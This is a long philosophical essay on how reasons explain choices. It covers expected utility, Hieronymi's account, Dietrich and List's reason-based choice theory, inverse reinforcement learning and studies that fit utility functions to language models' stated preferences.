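
José Luis Bermúdez claims, more generally, that no single account of utility is suitable for all three jobs people give decision theory. Buchak (2009), in a review of his book *Decision Theory and Rationality*, describes these jobs as guiding one's own choices, assessing whether someone chose rationally, and explaining and predicting what people do.

Suppose first that utility only measures the preferences that a person's choices reveal. The walker can use this notion of utility to make her preferences consistent, so it offers her some guidance. But Bermúdez thinks it is too weak for assessment, because it places no limits on what she may choose in a new situation. It also can't explain her choices, because it doesn't identify what caused them.

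We could instead count something as an agent's preference only if her choices agree with what she says she prefers. Suppose she says she would rather walk without an umbrella but then takes one. She has to decide whether to endorse what she said or what she did. To decide, she needs a considered preference between the two, and if her words and choices disagree about that too, she faces the same problem again. So this account neither guides her nor lets us assess her.

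Or we could say that utility measures how good the outcomes really are, which would let us criticise even her choices in new situations. But she can only act on what she believes to be good, so facts about goodness that she doesn't know can't guide her or explain what she did.

Bermúdez finds a similar conflict over how to describe outcomes. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that threatens 600 lives. Most preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. But when the experimenters described the same options in terms of deaths, most preferred a one-in-three chance that nobody dies to the certain loss of 400 lives. We can explain these answers only if we treat "200 saved" and "400 lost" as different outcomes, because people reacted to them differently. But to assess the answers, we presumably need to treat them as the same outcome,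 since the same people live and die.

In an example from the philosopher Frederic Schick, a surgeon is operating on a man who has committed a terrible murder. The surgeon assigns one utility to "the patient lives" and another to "the murderer lives", although these are the same event. We can't understand the surgeon's choice without knowing which description he had in mind. John Broome proposes that we treat outcomes as different only if it could be rational to prefer one to the other. Bermúdez objects that we would then need to know which preferences are rational before we could use expected utility theory to assess anyone.

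He then argues that the three jobs depend on each other, so a theory that can't do all of them can't do any. Buchak finds this less convincing. She points out that we can assess people for things they couldn't have used the theory to deliberate about, such as how they set up the decision. If that is right, we can use different versions of the theory for different jobs.

This would rescue decision theory but make it harder to treat expected value as the agent's reason. Her motivating reason would have to be something she could take into account, and the utilities that best predict her choices needn't be. For example, an economist could predict the walker's behaviour very accurately with a utility function that meant nothing to the walker.

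### Options that cannot be ranked

So far we have assumed that agents can rank their options. Suppose Mira has to choose between a place at a conservatory and a nursing job near her parents. She sees good reasons for each and doesn't think either is better. But she doesn't think they are exactly equal. If they were, an extra £500 from the conservatory would decide the matter, and it doesn't.

No utility function can represent this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rational choice explains that someone with a utility function prefers whichever outcome has the higher number and is indifferent if the numbers are the same. If the conservatory and the nursing job had the same number, the conservatory with an extra £500 would have a higher one, and Mira would prefer it to the nursing job. She violates the axiom of completeness, but this needn't make her irrational. *Risk*, a chapter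 of Schwarz's textbook, notes that anyone who uses the axioms to argue for maximising expected utility has to explain why rationality requires those axioms.

We could describe Mira with several utility functions, some favouring music and others nursing, and say that she prefers an option only if all of them favour it. This seems more accurate, but it leaves her without a preference between the two. If she goes to the conservatory, we can't explain her choice by saying that music was worth more to her. A behaviourist could say that she revealed a preference for music by choosing it, but that only restates her choice.

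Hausman says that people who can't compare their alternatives can't choose on the basis of reasons, which would mean that Mira chose without a reason. Bridges (2023), in *Beyond ‘Rationalism’*, discusses a similar argument that Joseph Raz attributes to "rationalists". They argue that if Mira's reasons don't explain why she chose music rather than nursing, they don't explain why she chose music at all, and her choice will be a mystery even to her.

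Raz thought that situations like Mira's were normal, and that reasons usually support several options without favoring one over the rest. He concluded that reasons only partly explain a choice. The rest of the explanation comes from the will, which includes attachments and wants that reason allows but doesn't require.

Bridges thinks Raz conceded too much. Bridges once decided to bake a cake to thank a neighbour for a kindness, though a bottle of wine would have done just as well. His reason for baking was that a cake would show his appreciation. This wasn't a reason against buying wine, and he had the same reason to buy it. Beliefs are different, since a reason to believe the neighbour is at home is also a reason not to believe he is out. Before baking, Bridges considered only whether the cake would interfere with his other aims, for example by breaking a promise to his wife not to use up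 the flour. It wouldn't, and that was enough for him to regard baking it as justified.

He also imagines asking a friend why she drove downtown. She says she wanted a haircut. When he asks why she didn't take the train, she says the new timetable is inconvenient, and when he asks about the timetable, she blames the mayor's budget. Her first answer already gives her reason for going. The others also help to explain why she drove, but we need them only if we want to know something else. "Why this rather than that?" is a further question, and it may not have an answer.

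This seems right about the cake. Mira's case is harder because whichever option she takes will damage something else she cares about, and so she can't use Bridges's simple test. He accepts that such cases require another way of judging an action good on the whole, but says the reasons still concern how the action serves the agent's ends. Mira can truthfully say that she went to the conservatory to become a better musician. But if her parents ask why that mattered more to her than living near them, she may have to say that it didn't matter more.

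Expected utility is most useful for the question Mira can't answer. The comparison of 8 against 7 explains why the walker took her umbrella rather than leaving it at home, provided that she can compare the two options. We also need "it might rain" to explain what she saw in taking it, because neither explanation replaces the other.

### The question the agent settled

If a reason explanation doesn't need a ranking, we need another account of how reasons explain actions. Hieronymi gives one in *Reasons for Action* (2011). In her example, Erin leaves a room because she mistakenly thinks a meeting is over. Erin took the meeting's being over to favour leaving. As with Othello, what she believed is false, so only her believing it can explain why she left. Hieronymi wants an explanation that uses only truths and still gives Erin's own reason its proper role in explaining what she did.

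Hieronymi doesn't think Davidson's pair of belief and desire is enough to explain an action. Davidson described a climber who wants to be safer and believes that letting go of a rope would make him so. The thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip. Like the man who broke the pot, he does by accident what he had a reason to do on purpose. He had the belief and the desire, but Hieronymi points out that he never treated his safety as a reason to let go.

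Her solution starts from the idea that a reason is a consideration that bears on a question. There are two questions in Erin's case. Erin's was whether to leave, and ours is why she left. Hieronymi answers ours by describing how Erin answered hers:

1. Erin took the meeting's being over to settle the question of whether to leave.
2. In settling it, she formed the intention to leave.
3. She carried out that intention by leaving.

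All of this is true even though the meeting was still going on. It also rules out the climber, because he never settled whether to let go.

The account doesn't require the agent to have compared every option. Mira may have settled the question of whether to go to the conservatory by considering how much she would learn there, without deciding that this was worth more than being near her parents. Hieronymi also allows that people can settle a question for no particular reason, which may best describe Quinn's man and his radios.

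On this view, expected value can sometimes be an agent's reason. An insurer who calculates the expected value of two policies and offers one because its figure is higher is acting for that reason. The walker didn't calculate anything. She decided whether to take her umbrella by considering that it might rain, and a theorist can work out the figures "8 against 7" to describe her choice.

Hieronymi admits that her account is minimal. She doesn't say what it is to take a consideration to settle a question, why someone does so, or how an intention leads to movement. She compares the account to saying that Erin won a match by earning more points than her opponent. This is true, but we learn little from it without the score or how Erin earned the points. Hieronymi also leaves open whether the explanation is causal, so someone who agrees with Davidson could try to fill in the details with beliefs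 and desires.

Hieronymi also doesn't explain how to find out which consideration settled the question. She can say what it would mean for Davidson's poisoner to have acted out of mercy, but not how we, or he, could check. Nor does she explain why a consideration settles a question on one occasion and not on another. We still need to know how much the walker minds getting wet, and how much she minds carrying an umbrella, to explain why "it might rain" settles the matter for her only when rain is likely enough.

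## The view that reasons can be built into the theory of choice

Franz Dietrich and Christian List try to combine the weighing of outcomes, which is missing from Hieronymi's account, with what the agent saw in those outcomes, which is missing from expected utility. On their view, an agent sees each option as a bundle of properties, only some of which matter to her at the time, and chooses the option whose bundle she ranks highest.

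Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from*, illustrate this with cakes. Suppose only sweetness and healthiness can matter to someone, and she ranks the combinations like this:

sweet and healthy > healthy only > sweet only > neither

A woman is choosing between an oat cake, which is healthy but not sweet, and a cream cake, which is sweet but not healthy. She prefers the oat cake when both properties matter to her, and the cream cake when she is thinking only about sweetness. Her preference between the cakes changes, but her ranking of the combinations of properties stays the same. Standard decision theory doesn't allow this. It treats preferences between fully described outcomes as fixed, so only new information can change which action someone prefers.

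In *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, Dietrich and List (2013) call the considerations that matter to an agent her motivating reasons. These reasons are close to what Thoma calls coarse-grained attitudes, but Dietrich and List make them part of the theory instead of something we use the theory to discover.

### Properties, salience and ranking

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, distinguish three kinds of property, using yoghurts in a supermarket as an example:

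- An option property depends only on the option, such as being low-fat.
- A relational property depends on both the option and the context, such as being the cheapest yoghurt on display.
- A context property depends only on the context, such as whether the shop is playing music.

The context includes the menu of available options. It can also include other features of the situation, such as which option is the default or whether the agent is drunk.

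A reasons structure has two parts. The salience function, M, specifies which properties matter to the agent in each context. The other part is a ranking of bundles of properties, which stays the same in every context. If P(x, K) is the set of all the properties that option x has in context K, then the agent sees x as the bundle

x_K = P(x, K) ∩ M(K)

which contains only those properties of x that matter to her in K. She is willing to choose x if its bundle ranks at least as high as the bundle of every other available option.

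Dietrich and List add the restriction that if two contexts have the same context properties, the same things must matter to the agent in both. We can't say that a shopper cared about fat on Monday but not on Tuesday unless we can point to a difference between the two days.

### The polite guest

Amartya Sen described a dinner guest who likes cake but thinks it rude to take the largest slice, so she takes the second-largest. She takes the medium slice when the host offers a small, a medium and a large one, but takes the small slice when the host offers only a small and a medium one.

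No ranking of the slices fits both choices. At the first party she took the medium slice when she could have had the small one, so she must prefer medium to small. At the second party she did the opposite. She can't be indifferent between them either, because both times she would have refused to swap.

Now suppose that two things always matter to her: how big a slice is and whether it is polite to take it. A slice is polite to take if it isn't the largest on offer, so politeness is a relational property. She sees the slices as follows.

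| | First party | Second party |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small slice | {small, polite} | {small, polite} |
| Medium slice | {medium, polite} | {medium} |
| Large slice | {large} | Not offered |
| Her choice | Medium | Small |

The following ranking of bundles explains both choices:

{large, polite} > {medium, polite} > {small, polite} > {large} > {medium} > {small}

It also implies that she would take the large slice if the host brought out an even larger one. Dietrich and List give a ranking of the same form for a guest who avoids taking the last fruit of its kind.

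Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that we can't tell whether someone's choices are consistent without referring to something outside those choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. For example, a guest's choices can look inconsistent until we know that she is following a rule of politeness.

We could also make her choices consistent by treating "the medium slice when there is a larger one" and "the medium slice when it is the largest" as different options. Dietrich and List object that we don't know in advance how the guest will see the slices, that she may see the same slice differently on different occasions, and that in an ordinary sense it is the same slice at both parties. The first objection seems the strongest, because when we ask for her reasons, we are asking which of these descriptions mattered to her.

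### The professor

Dietrich and List also describe a professor who votes for a university reform if the dean and president have followed the proper procedures, but against it if they haven't. The reform, its consequences and the available options are the same in both cases. We explained the cake example by a difference in the menu, but here we have to look at the rest of the context.

Suppose the professor cares about whether a vote improves the university and whether it rewards a breach of procedure. His ranking might be:

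{improves the university} > { } > {improves the university, rewards a breach}

He sees a vote against the reform as the empty bundle, so he supports the reform after a fair process and opposes it after a breach.

A less flattering reasons structure would fit the same votes. Perhaps a breach makes the professor so angry that he stops thinking about the university and cares only about thwarting the dean. The breach would then change what matters to him, whereas in the more flattering version the same two things matter to him throughout, one of which concerns procedure. A utility function that gives "reform after a breach" a low number would fit both versions equally well, even though their reasons structures differ.

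Dietrich and List suggest that people who follow norms tend to resemble the principled professor, while framing effects tend to come from changes in what people care about. Another of their characters, William, takes fruit politely until the smell of chocolate makes him forget his manners and take the biggest piece.

We can't determine from either structure whether the professor was right. To justify his vote, we would need to show that he cared about the right things and ranked them acceptably. Dietrich and List describe a policy maker who supports invading a country because it would make oil cheap. He might later cite a better reason that would have led to the same preference. Dietrich and List would then call his preference justifiable, but the better reason still wouldn't explain it.

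### Which choices have a reason-based explanation

Whether a reasons structure fits someone's choices depends on which properties we allow ourselves to cite. For any given list of properties, Dietrich and List prove that some reasons structure fits if and only if the choices meet two conditions:

- If two available options have exactly the same listed properties, the agent is willing to choose both or neither.
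- Suppose that, for each bundle now available, the agent has at some time chosen bundle S when that bundle was also available. Then if S is available now, she is willing to choose it.

If we list only the sizes of the slices, the guest breaks the condition about past choices. She chose a medium slice when a small one was available, so she should be willing to take the medium one at the second party. If we add politeness to the list, she meets both conditions. But no reasons structure would fit if she took the medium slice at one party and the small one at another with the same menu, and we could find no listed difference between the parties.

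The framework does allow some strange choices. In an example from Dietrich and List's 2013 paper, someone is choosing between three cars:

- A Hummer, which is fast and big.
- A Beetle, which is fast and green.
- A hybrid, which is big and green.

With all three features in mind, she likes the cars equally. But when she compares two cars, she thinks only about the features that distinguish them. She ranks speed above size, size above greenness, and greenness above speed. So she chooses the Beetle over the hybrid, the hybrid over the Hummer, and the Hummer over the Beetle. No ranking of the cars fits these choices. The reasons structure shows where the cycle comes from, but the cycle is still just as odd, because her ranking of the features is cyclic too.

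### Predicting choices among new options

We can't use a ranking of options to predict choices involving an option that isn't in it. If we know only that someone prefers apples to bananas, we can't predict whether she would choose a mango over either. Properties can help because new options often combine familiar properties. Dietrich and List describe three ways of predicting choices from a reasons structure that fits the choices we have seen: cautious, semi-courageous and courageous.

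Suppose we have only seen the polite guest choose slices of chocolate cake, and flavour is on our list of properties. A cautious prediction covers only menus that offer the same complete bundles as one we have already seen, so we can't make one about lemon cake. In a semi-courageous prediction, we ignore properties that don't matter to her. If the lemon slices come in familiar sizes and the party is otherwise like an earlier one, we can predict that she will take the second-largest.

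In a courageous prediction, we also ignore features of the context that have never affected what she cares about. Even if this is the first party with candles, we predict she will be polite.

Each step requires a stronger assumption about the agent. If we had watched William only at dinners without chocolate, our reasons structure would fit everything he had done. A courageous prediction would then be that he chooses politely from a basket containing a chocolate-covered pear, and it would be wrong. Dietrich and List conclude that we need to observe a large and varied sample of contexts before we can trust such predictions.

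### Back to expected utility

Dietrich and List extend their theory to uncertain outcomes by giving each bundle a numerical weight. The utility of an outcome is the weight of the bundle the agent sees in it, and she chooses the action with the highest expected weight. For the walker with the umbrella, the weights could be:

- {dry, hands free}: 10
- {dry}: 8
- {hands free}: 0

Taking the umbrella still scores 8 and leaving it scores 7. But we can no longer rename the outcomes X, Y and Z without losing part of the theory, because the theory now includes what she cares about.

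It can also explain why her neighbour takes an umbrella whenever there is any chance of rain. He might give each bundle the same weight she does but not care whether his hands are free. He then sees every dry walk as {dry}. The umbrella guarantees him that bundle, so leaving it at home can only make things worse. Standard expected utility theory is the special case in which the same properties always matter and there are enough of them to distinguish any outcomes the agent values differently.

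### Choosing what one can give a reason for

Dietrich and List present their framework as a formal development of earlier work in psychology. Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993), in *Reason-based choice*, proposed that people facing a hard choice often look for reasons that would justify one option to themselves and others. This can make their choices inconsistent.

In one experiment, Tversky and Shafir asked students to imagine that they had just taken a tough exam and could buy a very cheap Christmas holiday in Hawaii. The offer would expire the next day. They told one group that they had passed, another that they had failed and would have to retake the exam after the holidays, and a third that the result would arrive the day after the offer expired. All three groups could pay a non-refundable $5 to keep the offer open for one more day.

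| | Passed | Failed | Result unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buy the holiday | 54% | 57% | 32% |
| Don't buy it | 16% | 12% | 7% |
| Pay $5 to wait | 30% | 31% | 61% |

Most students who knew their exam result bought the holiday, whether they had passed or failed, but most of those who didn't know it paid to find out first. This pattern violates Savage's sure-thing principle, that you should choose something when you don't know whether an event has happened if you would choose it either way. Shafir and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that the holiday is a reward for students who passed and a consolation for those who failed, while students who don't know their result have no definite reason to go.

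Some students may have wanted the holiday only if they passed, and others only if they failed, but there seem to be too few of them to explain why 61 per cent paid to wait for the result. When the experimenters gave both versions to another group, two thirds made the same choice in each, so the result seems to have made a difference to only about a third of students.

It is harder to show that the missing reason put them off. They may simply have disliked deciding before they knew the result. The best evidence against this came from a similar experiment on gambling. Students imagined a coin toss that could win them $200 or lose them $100, and said whether they would play a second time. 69 per cent would play again after a win and 59 per cent after a loss, but only 36 per cent would play again without knowing the result. When the experimenters changed the first round so that players would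 be ahead whatever happened, 73 per cent accepted without knowing. Players now had the same reason to accept in either case, and the uncertainty no longer deterred most of them.

Ziano and colleagues repeated the original holiday and gambling problems in 2021. FORRT's *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, an entry in an atlas of replications, reports that the holiday effect replicated and was somewhat larger than in the original study (0.30 against 0.22 on a scale of association from 0 to 1), but that the gambling results did not match the original. So people seem to pay for information that won't change their choice, but the evidence that they do so because they lack a reason for choosing is weaker than it looked in 1993.

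Shafir and colleagues also use "reason" for any factor that affects a decision, even if the person can't recognise it. Some of these factors may therefore explain a choice without being motivating reasons.

### Whether the framework can fit anything

Shafir and colleagues admit that almost anything can count as a reason, so it is easy to rationalise a decision afterwards. Dietrich and List's framework seems to face the same problem. In another experiment, Simonson and Tversky offered people $6 or an elegant pen, and 36 per cent took the pen. When they added a less attractive pen, 46 per cent took the elegant one. Dietrich and List can explain this "attraction effect" by supposing that people care about how many of the other options an option clearly beats. If people had instead avoided the elegant pen when the other one was added, we could have explained that too, by supposing that they prefer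 options that beat fewer others. *The Limits of Attraction* (2016) also reports failed attempts to replicate five studies that had found the effect with realistic options, including two by Simonson and Tversky.

Dietrich and List accept that some lists of properties make the framework empty. If we allow properties such as "being the medium slice at the first party", we can fit any choices at all, and the explanation will be no better than "I preferred it". They reply that any particular reasons structure can still be false, and that the whole framework can fail once we settle on a sensible list. In their 2012 paper, they point out that even a loose restriction limits the preferences someone can have. If at most three properties can matter to her at once, she can distinguish at most eight levels of preference, because three properties form only eight combinations.

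They add that ordinary decision theory has the same problem if it allows any redescription of the options. They compare this to what the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier did when he found that Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's theory. He posited an unseen planet, Vulcan, instead of giving the theory up. Scientists always test a theory together with other assumptions, and in the theory of choice the other assumption is the list of properties.

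This seems right, but it means that we can't use the framework to work out which properties a person could plausibly care about. We have to supply that knowledge ourselves, as we did when we redescribed the outcomes in Allais's example. Predictions are a better safeguard. We can predict what the guest will do at a third party from a structure that includes politeness, but not from one that includes only "the medium slice at the first party".

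### Multi-attribute utility theory under another name

Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, calls Dietrich and List's proposal a "rebranded version of multi-attribute utility theory" with some added flexibility. Multi-attribute utility theory is a standard tool for helping people make decisions. It evaluates each option as a combination of attributes, such as a flat's rent, size and distance from work. Schwarz likes the theory, and Dietrich and List cite it as related work that doesn't use the language of reasons.

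The added flexibility lets different properties matter in different contexts. Schwarz doubts that we need this to explain choices that depend on the menu, and the polite guest supports him, since the same two properties matter to her at both parties. Dietrich and List even prove that we never need it to fit a set of choices. In one of their examples, a man picks a fruit at random unless the basket also contains chocolate, which makes him hungry and leads him to pick the largest fruit. We could instead say that he always cares about both size and the presence of chocolate, and ranks larger fruit higher only in bundles of properties that include it. Dietrich and List reply that this credits him with more concerns than he plausibly has, and that the two structures can lead to different predictions in new contexts. Their reply assumes, as mentalists do, that the structure describes his mind,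 so Schwarz's point still holds if we only want to summarise the man's choices.

Schwarz's other objection is that the model can include properties that aren't the agent's reasons and leave out reasons she does have. Suppose it is raining and you are carrying an umbrella. The rain is a good reason to carry it. But it is raining in both complete outcomes, with the umbrella and without it. The outcome with the umbrella is better because you stay dry and warm. Schwarz concludes that Dietrich and List capture what ultimately matters to an agent but leave out the facts that connect her options to it.

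Dietrich and List could list "it is raining" as a context property and say that a walker ranks {raining, umbrella} above {raining}. That would fit her choice to take an umbrella, but it would treat this preference as basic, when she has it only because umbrellas keep her dry. In their extended theory, the chance of rain affects her choice through the probabilities, and the weights apply to being dry and having her hands free. Her belief about rain is therefore part of the theory but isn't classed as one of her reasons, even though "it might rain" is her motivating reason and staying dry is closer to a goal.

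Schwarz illustrates the opposite problem with a case in which you prefer coffee to tea for its taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A model in which only the colour of the cup matters to you would predict your choice perfectly, although colour isn't your reason. Dietrich and List mention several possible accounts of what makes a property such as taste matter, but don't choose between them. Perhaps a property matters once the agent can form the concept of it, once she understands vividly what it involves, or when she pays attention to it. Schwarz suggests that they could define the properties that matter as the agent's reasons, but then they couldn't use those properties to explain what a reason is.

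We could serve the coffee in a blue cup and see whether you still take it. Dietrich and List recommend tests like this, where a property counts only if adding or removing it would change the choice. They would also accept what people say about their choices, and measurements of the brain, as evidence. These methods are ways to find out whether taste or colour moved you, but we would still need an account like Davidson's or Hieronymi's to say what it is for taste to be your reason.

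## Whether behaviour can show which goal an agent had

Changing the cups can show whether you chose the coffee for its taste or for its red cup, because the two explanations predict different choices. Other rival explanations predict the same behaviour however we change the situation. This is a problem for anyone who explains an action by its goal, since "she did it to stay dry" is a good explanation only if staying dry was her goal.

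### A utility function for any behaviour

Just as we can write a reward function that favours whatever rule an agent follows, we can write a utility function that favours whatever it does. Grace (2021) gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground, with a utility function that returns 1 if the creature does what it in fact does.

Any behaviour, even behaviour that follows no rule, maximises expected utility under some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to the exact history of what the agent did and what happened to it, and 0 to every other history. Any other action would have made that history impossible, so everything the agent did maximised expected utility. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* credits the point to the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who used it against the idea that agents with coherent preferences must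 be pursuing goals. If some behaviour has no goal, we can't infer that an agent has a goal from the fact that it maximises some utility function.

### Many rewards, one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning infers, from an agent's behaviour, a reward function that would explain it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the full set of reward functions for which a given policy (a rule that assigns an action to each state) is optimal. The set always includes a constant reward, as Martin notes in a lecture on the subject. If every state earns the same reward, all policies do equally well, so the observed policy is optimal.

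The can-collecting robot is a less trivial case. With a low battery and two periods left, it went to the charger because it could then collect more cans in the second period. It would have made the same move if it had earned 1 for every period on the charger and nothing for cans. Someone who saw only that move couldn't tell which reward the robot had, but could find out by giving it a full battery. A robot rewarded for cans would go out searching, while one rewarded for charging would go back to the charger.

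Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, distinguish two familiar kinds of ambiguity. The first is harmless because it concerns only the zero and the unit of the reward scale, which are as arbitrary as those of a utility scale. We can resolve the second, which the robot's case illustrates, by watching the agent in enough different environments. Both claims assume that the agent chooses well.

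### Wanting the opposite and choosing badly

People often don't choose well, so Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a reward function and a planner. The planner is whatever turns the rewards into actions, including the agent's biases and mistakes. We see only the actions, and many combinations of reward and planner produce the same ones. For example, four walkers with different combinations could all take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 30 per cent.

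| What the walker wants | Score for carrying | Score for leaving | How she chooses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To stay dry without much bother | 8 | 7 | Takes the higher score |
| To get soaked | −8 | −7 | Takes the lower score |
| To do exactly what she does | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher score |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed rule, whatever the scores |

The second walker has the first walker's utilities with their signs reversed. For her, a soaking is the best outcome, at 0, and a dry walk with her hands free is the worst, at −10. She always picks the option with the lowest expected utility, so she carries an umbrella. Watching her in other weather won't distinguish her from the first walker, because reversing both the utilities and the choice rule leads to the same choice at every chance of rain. Below 20 per cent, both leave the umbrella at home. The other two walkers can also match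 them, if their rule is to carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain is above 20 per cent.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the first explanation is not the simplest. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would write it out. The second explanation needs only a couple of extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as the first. The last two are simpler still. A short program can work out the behaviour from any combination of reward and planner, so no combination can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The last two explanations consist of little more than a description of the behaviour, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be.

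A realistic account of a person contains much more. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. If we call this a bias, our account of the planner has to include how large the bias is for each product.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the claim about the simple explanations, provided that the programming language is reasonable, since someone could design a language in which the right answer had the shortest code. They only conjecture that realistic accounts are more complex, but the evidence on human biases makes this plausible.

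The same problem arises with Allais's urn. Someone who insists on the certain £1,000 may make this odd choice because her planner overreacts to a small risk, or because her goals include avoiding the frustration of losing. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people disagreed about which answers to Allais's problem were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

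Still, we routinely judge what other people want and where they go wrong, and our judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, and that we don't learn these assumptions from observation alone. Lewis's Principle of Charity is one such assumption. It rules out the explanation that the walker longs to be soaked, since we wouldn't want that in her place.

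### Narrowing the possibilities

We could limit what the utilities can be about. Suppose a man pays a penny to swap his cherry for a banana, a penny to swap the banana for an apple, and a penny to swap the apple for a cherry. If he cares only about which fruit and how much money he ends up with, and prefers more money to less, no utility function makes his trades optimal, because he ends up with a cherry again and is three pennies poorer. But if he can also care about the history, the trades could be optimal, since he might just enjoy trading. The triviality argument relies on allowing preferences about history. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* makes the related point that the argument is sound but leaves out an important connection between von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and goals.

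We can't exclude histories from what an agent may care about, though. The professor who opposed a reform because the dean had broken the rules cared about how the reform came about, and anyone who wants to keep a promise also cares about the past. We have to judge which histories a person could plausibly care about, and that judgement is the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind.

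Testing predictions in new situations is a better remedy for part of the problem. A utility function that assigns 1 to yesterday's exact history doesn't help us predict anything about tomorrow. The two explanations of the robot's behaviour make different predictions once its battery is full. But new situations can't distinguish the first walker from the second, because both would act the same way in every one.

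Perhaps we could look inside the walker for the state that represents how bad a soaking would be, then weaken that state and see whether she still takes the umbrella. The first walker would leave the umbrella at home, but the fourth would still take it. This kind of intervention might even show whether Davidson's poisoner acted from mercy or for convenience.

It is harder to see how behaviour would distinguish the second walker from the first. Engineers often write programs that minimise a cost function instead of maximising a reward, and nobody concludes that these programs want high costs. If the only difference between the walkers is that the second one's numbers are negative and she picks the lowest, she may just be the first walker in a different notation. To make her a different person, we would have to add something else, such as delight when the rain soaks her.

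### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that a system has a goal if we can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it does, and that having a goal involves nothing more. We could predict a chess computer's next move from the physics of its circuits (the physical stance) or from how its program is meant to work (the design stance). It is usually much easier to assume that the computer wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will choose a good move, which Dennett called the intentional stance. If this reliably predicts the computer's moves, then on Dennett's view the computer has the goal of winning in the same sense that anything has a goal.

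This doesn't make goals imaginary. Someone who could calculate every voltage in the computer, but had never thought of it as trying to win, would miss a real pattern. For example, they wouldn't see why a computer with completely different circuits makes the same move.

The intentional stance gives us no reason to say that the twitching creature wants to twitch, because this predicts nothing that we couldn't predict from "it twitches". The stance also excludes the second walker, because anyone who adopts it assumes from the start that the agent will do roughly what makes sense given its goals.

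However, that assumption comes from the interpreter, not the behaviour. Dennett also accepted that two interpretations might predict behaviour equally well, and that there might then be no further fact about which was right. So he has to allow that there may be no answer to whether the poisoner acted from mercy, if both desires would have led him to do the same things. Anyone who agrees with Davidson that there is an answer will want to know what went on inside the poisoner, because good predictions won't settle the question.

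### Fitting utilities to language models

Language models are a useful test case because researchers can ask a model the same question many times, change the wording, and inspect its internal states. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". In most experiments, they asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options to cancel out any bias towards one letter.

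They then looked for utilities that would reproduce the answers. Since a model doesn't always give the same answer, they treated the utility of each outcome as varying around an average, μ, with a variance of σ². The probability that the model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. If x has an average of 1.0 and y an average of 0.2, and both have a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(0.8), so the model should pick x about 79 per cent of the time.

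Larger models matched this pattern more closely. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model picks x over y, y over z, and z over x. As models grew larger, the utility of a gamble also came closer to the expected utility of its prizes. Mazeika and colleagues then asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

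They also used simple statistical tools called probes to predict the utilities from a model's internal activity. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. This suggests that information about the utilities is present in the model, but not that the model uses it to choose, since a probe could succeed by detecting how pleasant an outcome sounds.

In another experiment, they retrained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to answer as a simulated citizens' assembly would. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. But they trained it on the assembly's answers, so we can't tell whether the training changed something like a goal or just the model's answers.

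### Rewording and reordering

When a model had no clear favourite, it sometimes picked the same letter whichever outcome the letter stood for. GPT-4o tended to pick A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the models expressing indifference when they have to choose, because averaging over both orders makes the utilities predict other choices better. This is reasonable, but it is also a normative assumption. One could say instead that the model likes the letter A, or that it has a bias towards A which sometimes hides what it prefers.

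The interpretation matters for their most striking result, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that results of this kind did not replicate when they let a model answer that it was indifferent. They also gave five leading models 180 survey questions from a study of public opinion in 15 countries. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for the answer as a number instead of in words, often changed the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

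In their own checks, Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities hardly changed when they translated the questions, added typing errors or relabelled the options. These results may be compatible, because a list that includes both a kayak and an asteroid strike will stay in much the same order even if many close comparisons change. Comparisons between the value of lives in different countries are probably closer, and the forced choice turns even a slight leaning into a preference.

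In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue that inconsistency in models isn't just noise around a single ranking. They tested seven models on every pair from lists of 50 items, using four wordings and both orders. In one task, the model had to decide which of two people a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it sacrificed the old woman rather than the athlete. The formula above can't produce a cycle like this, because it always favours the outcome with the higher average. The models' choices remained inconsistent even when the wording and order were fixed.

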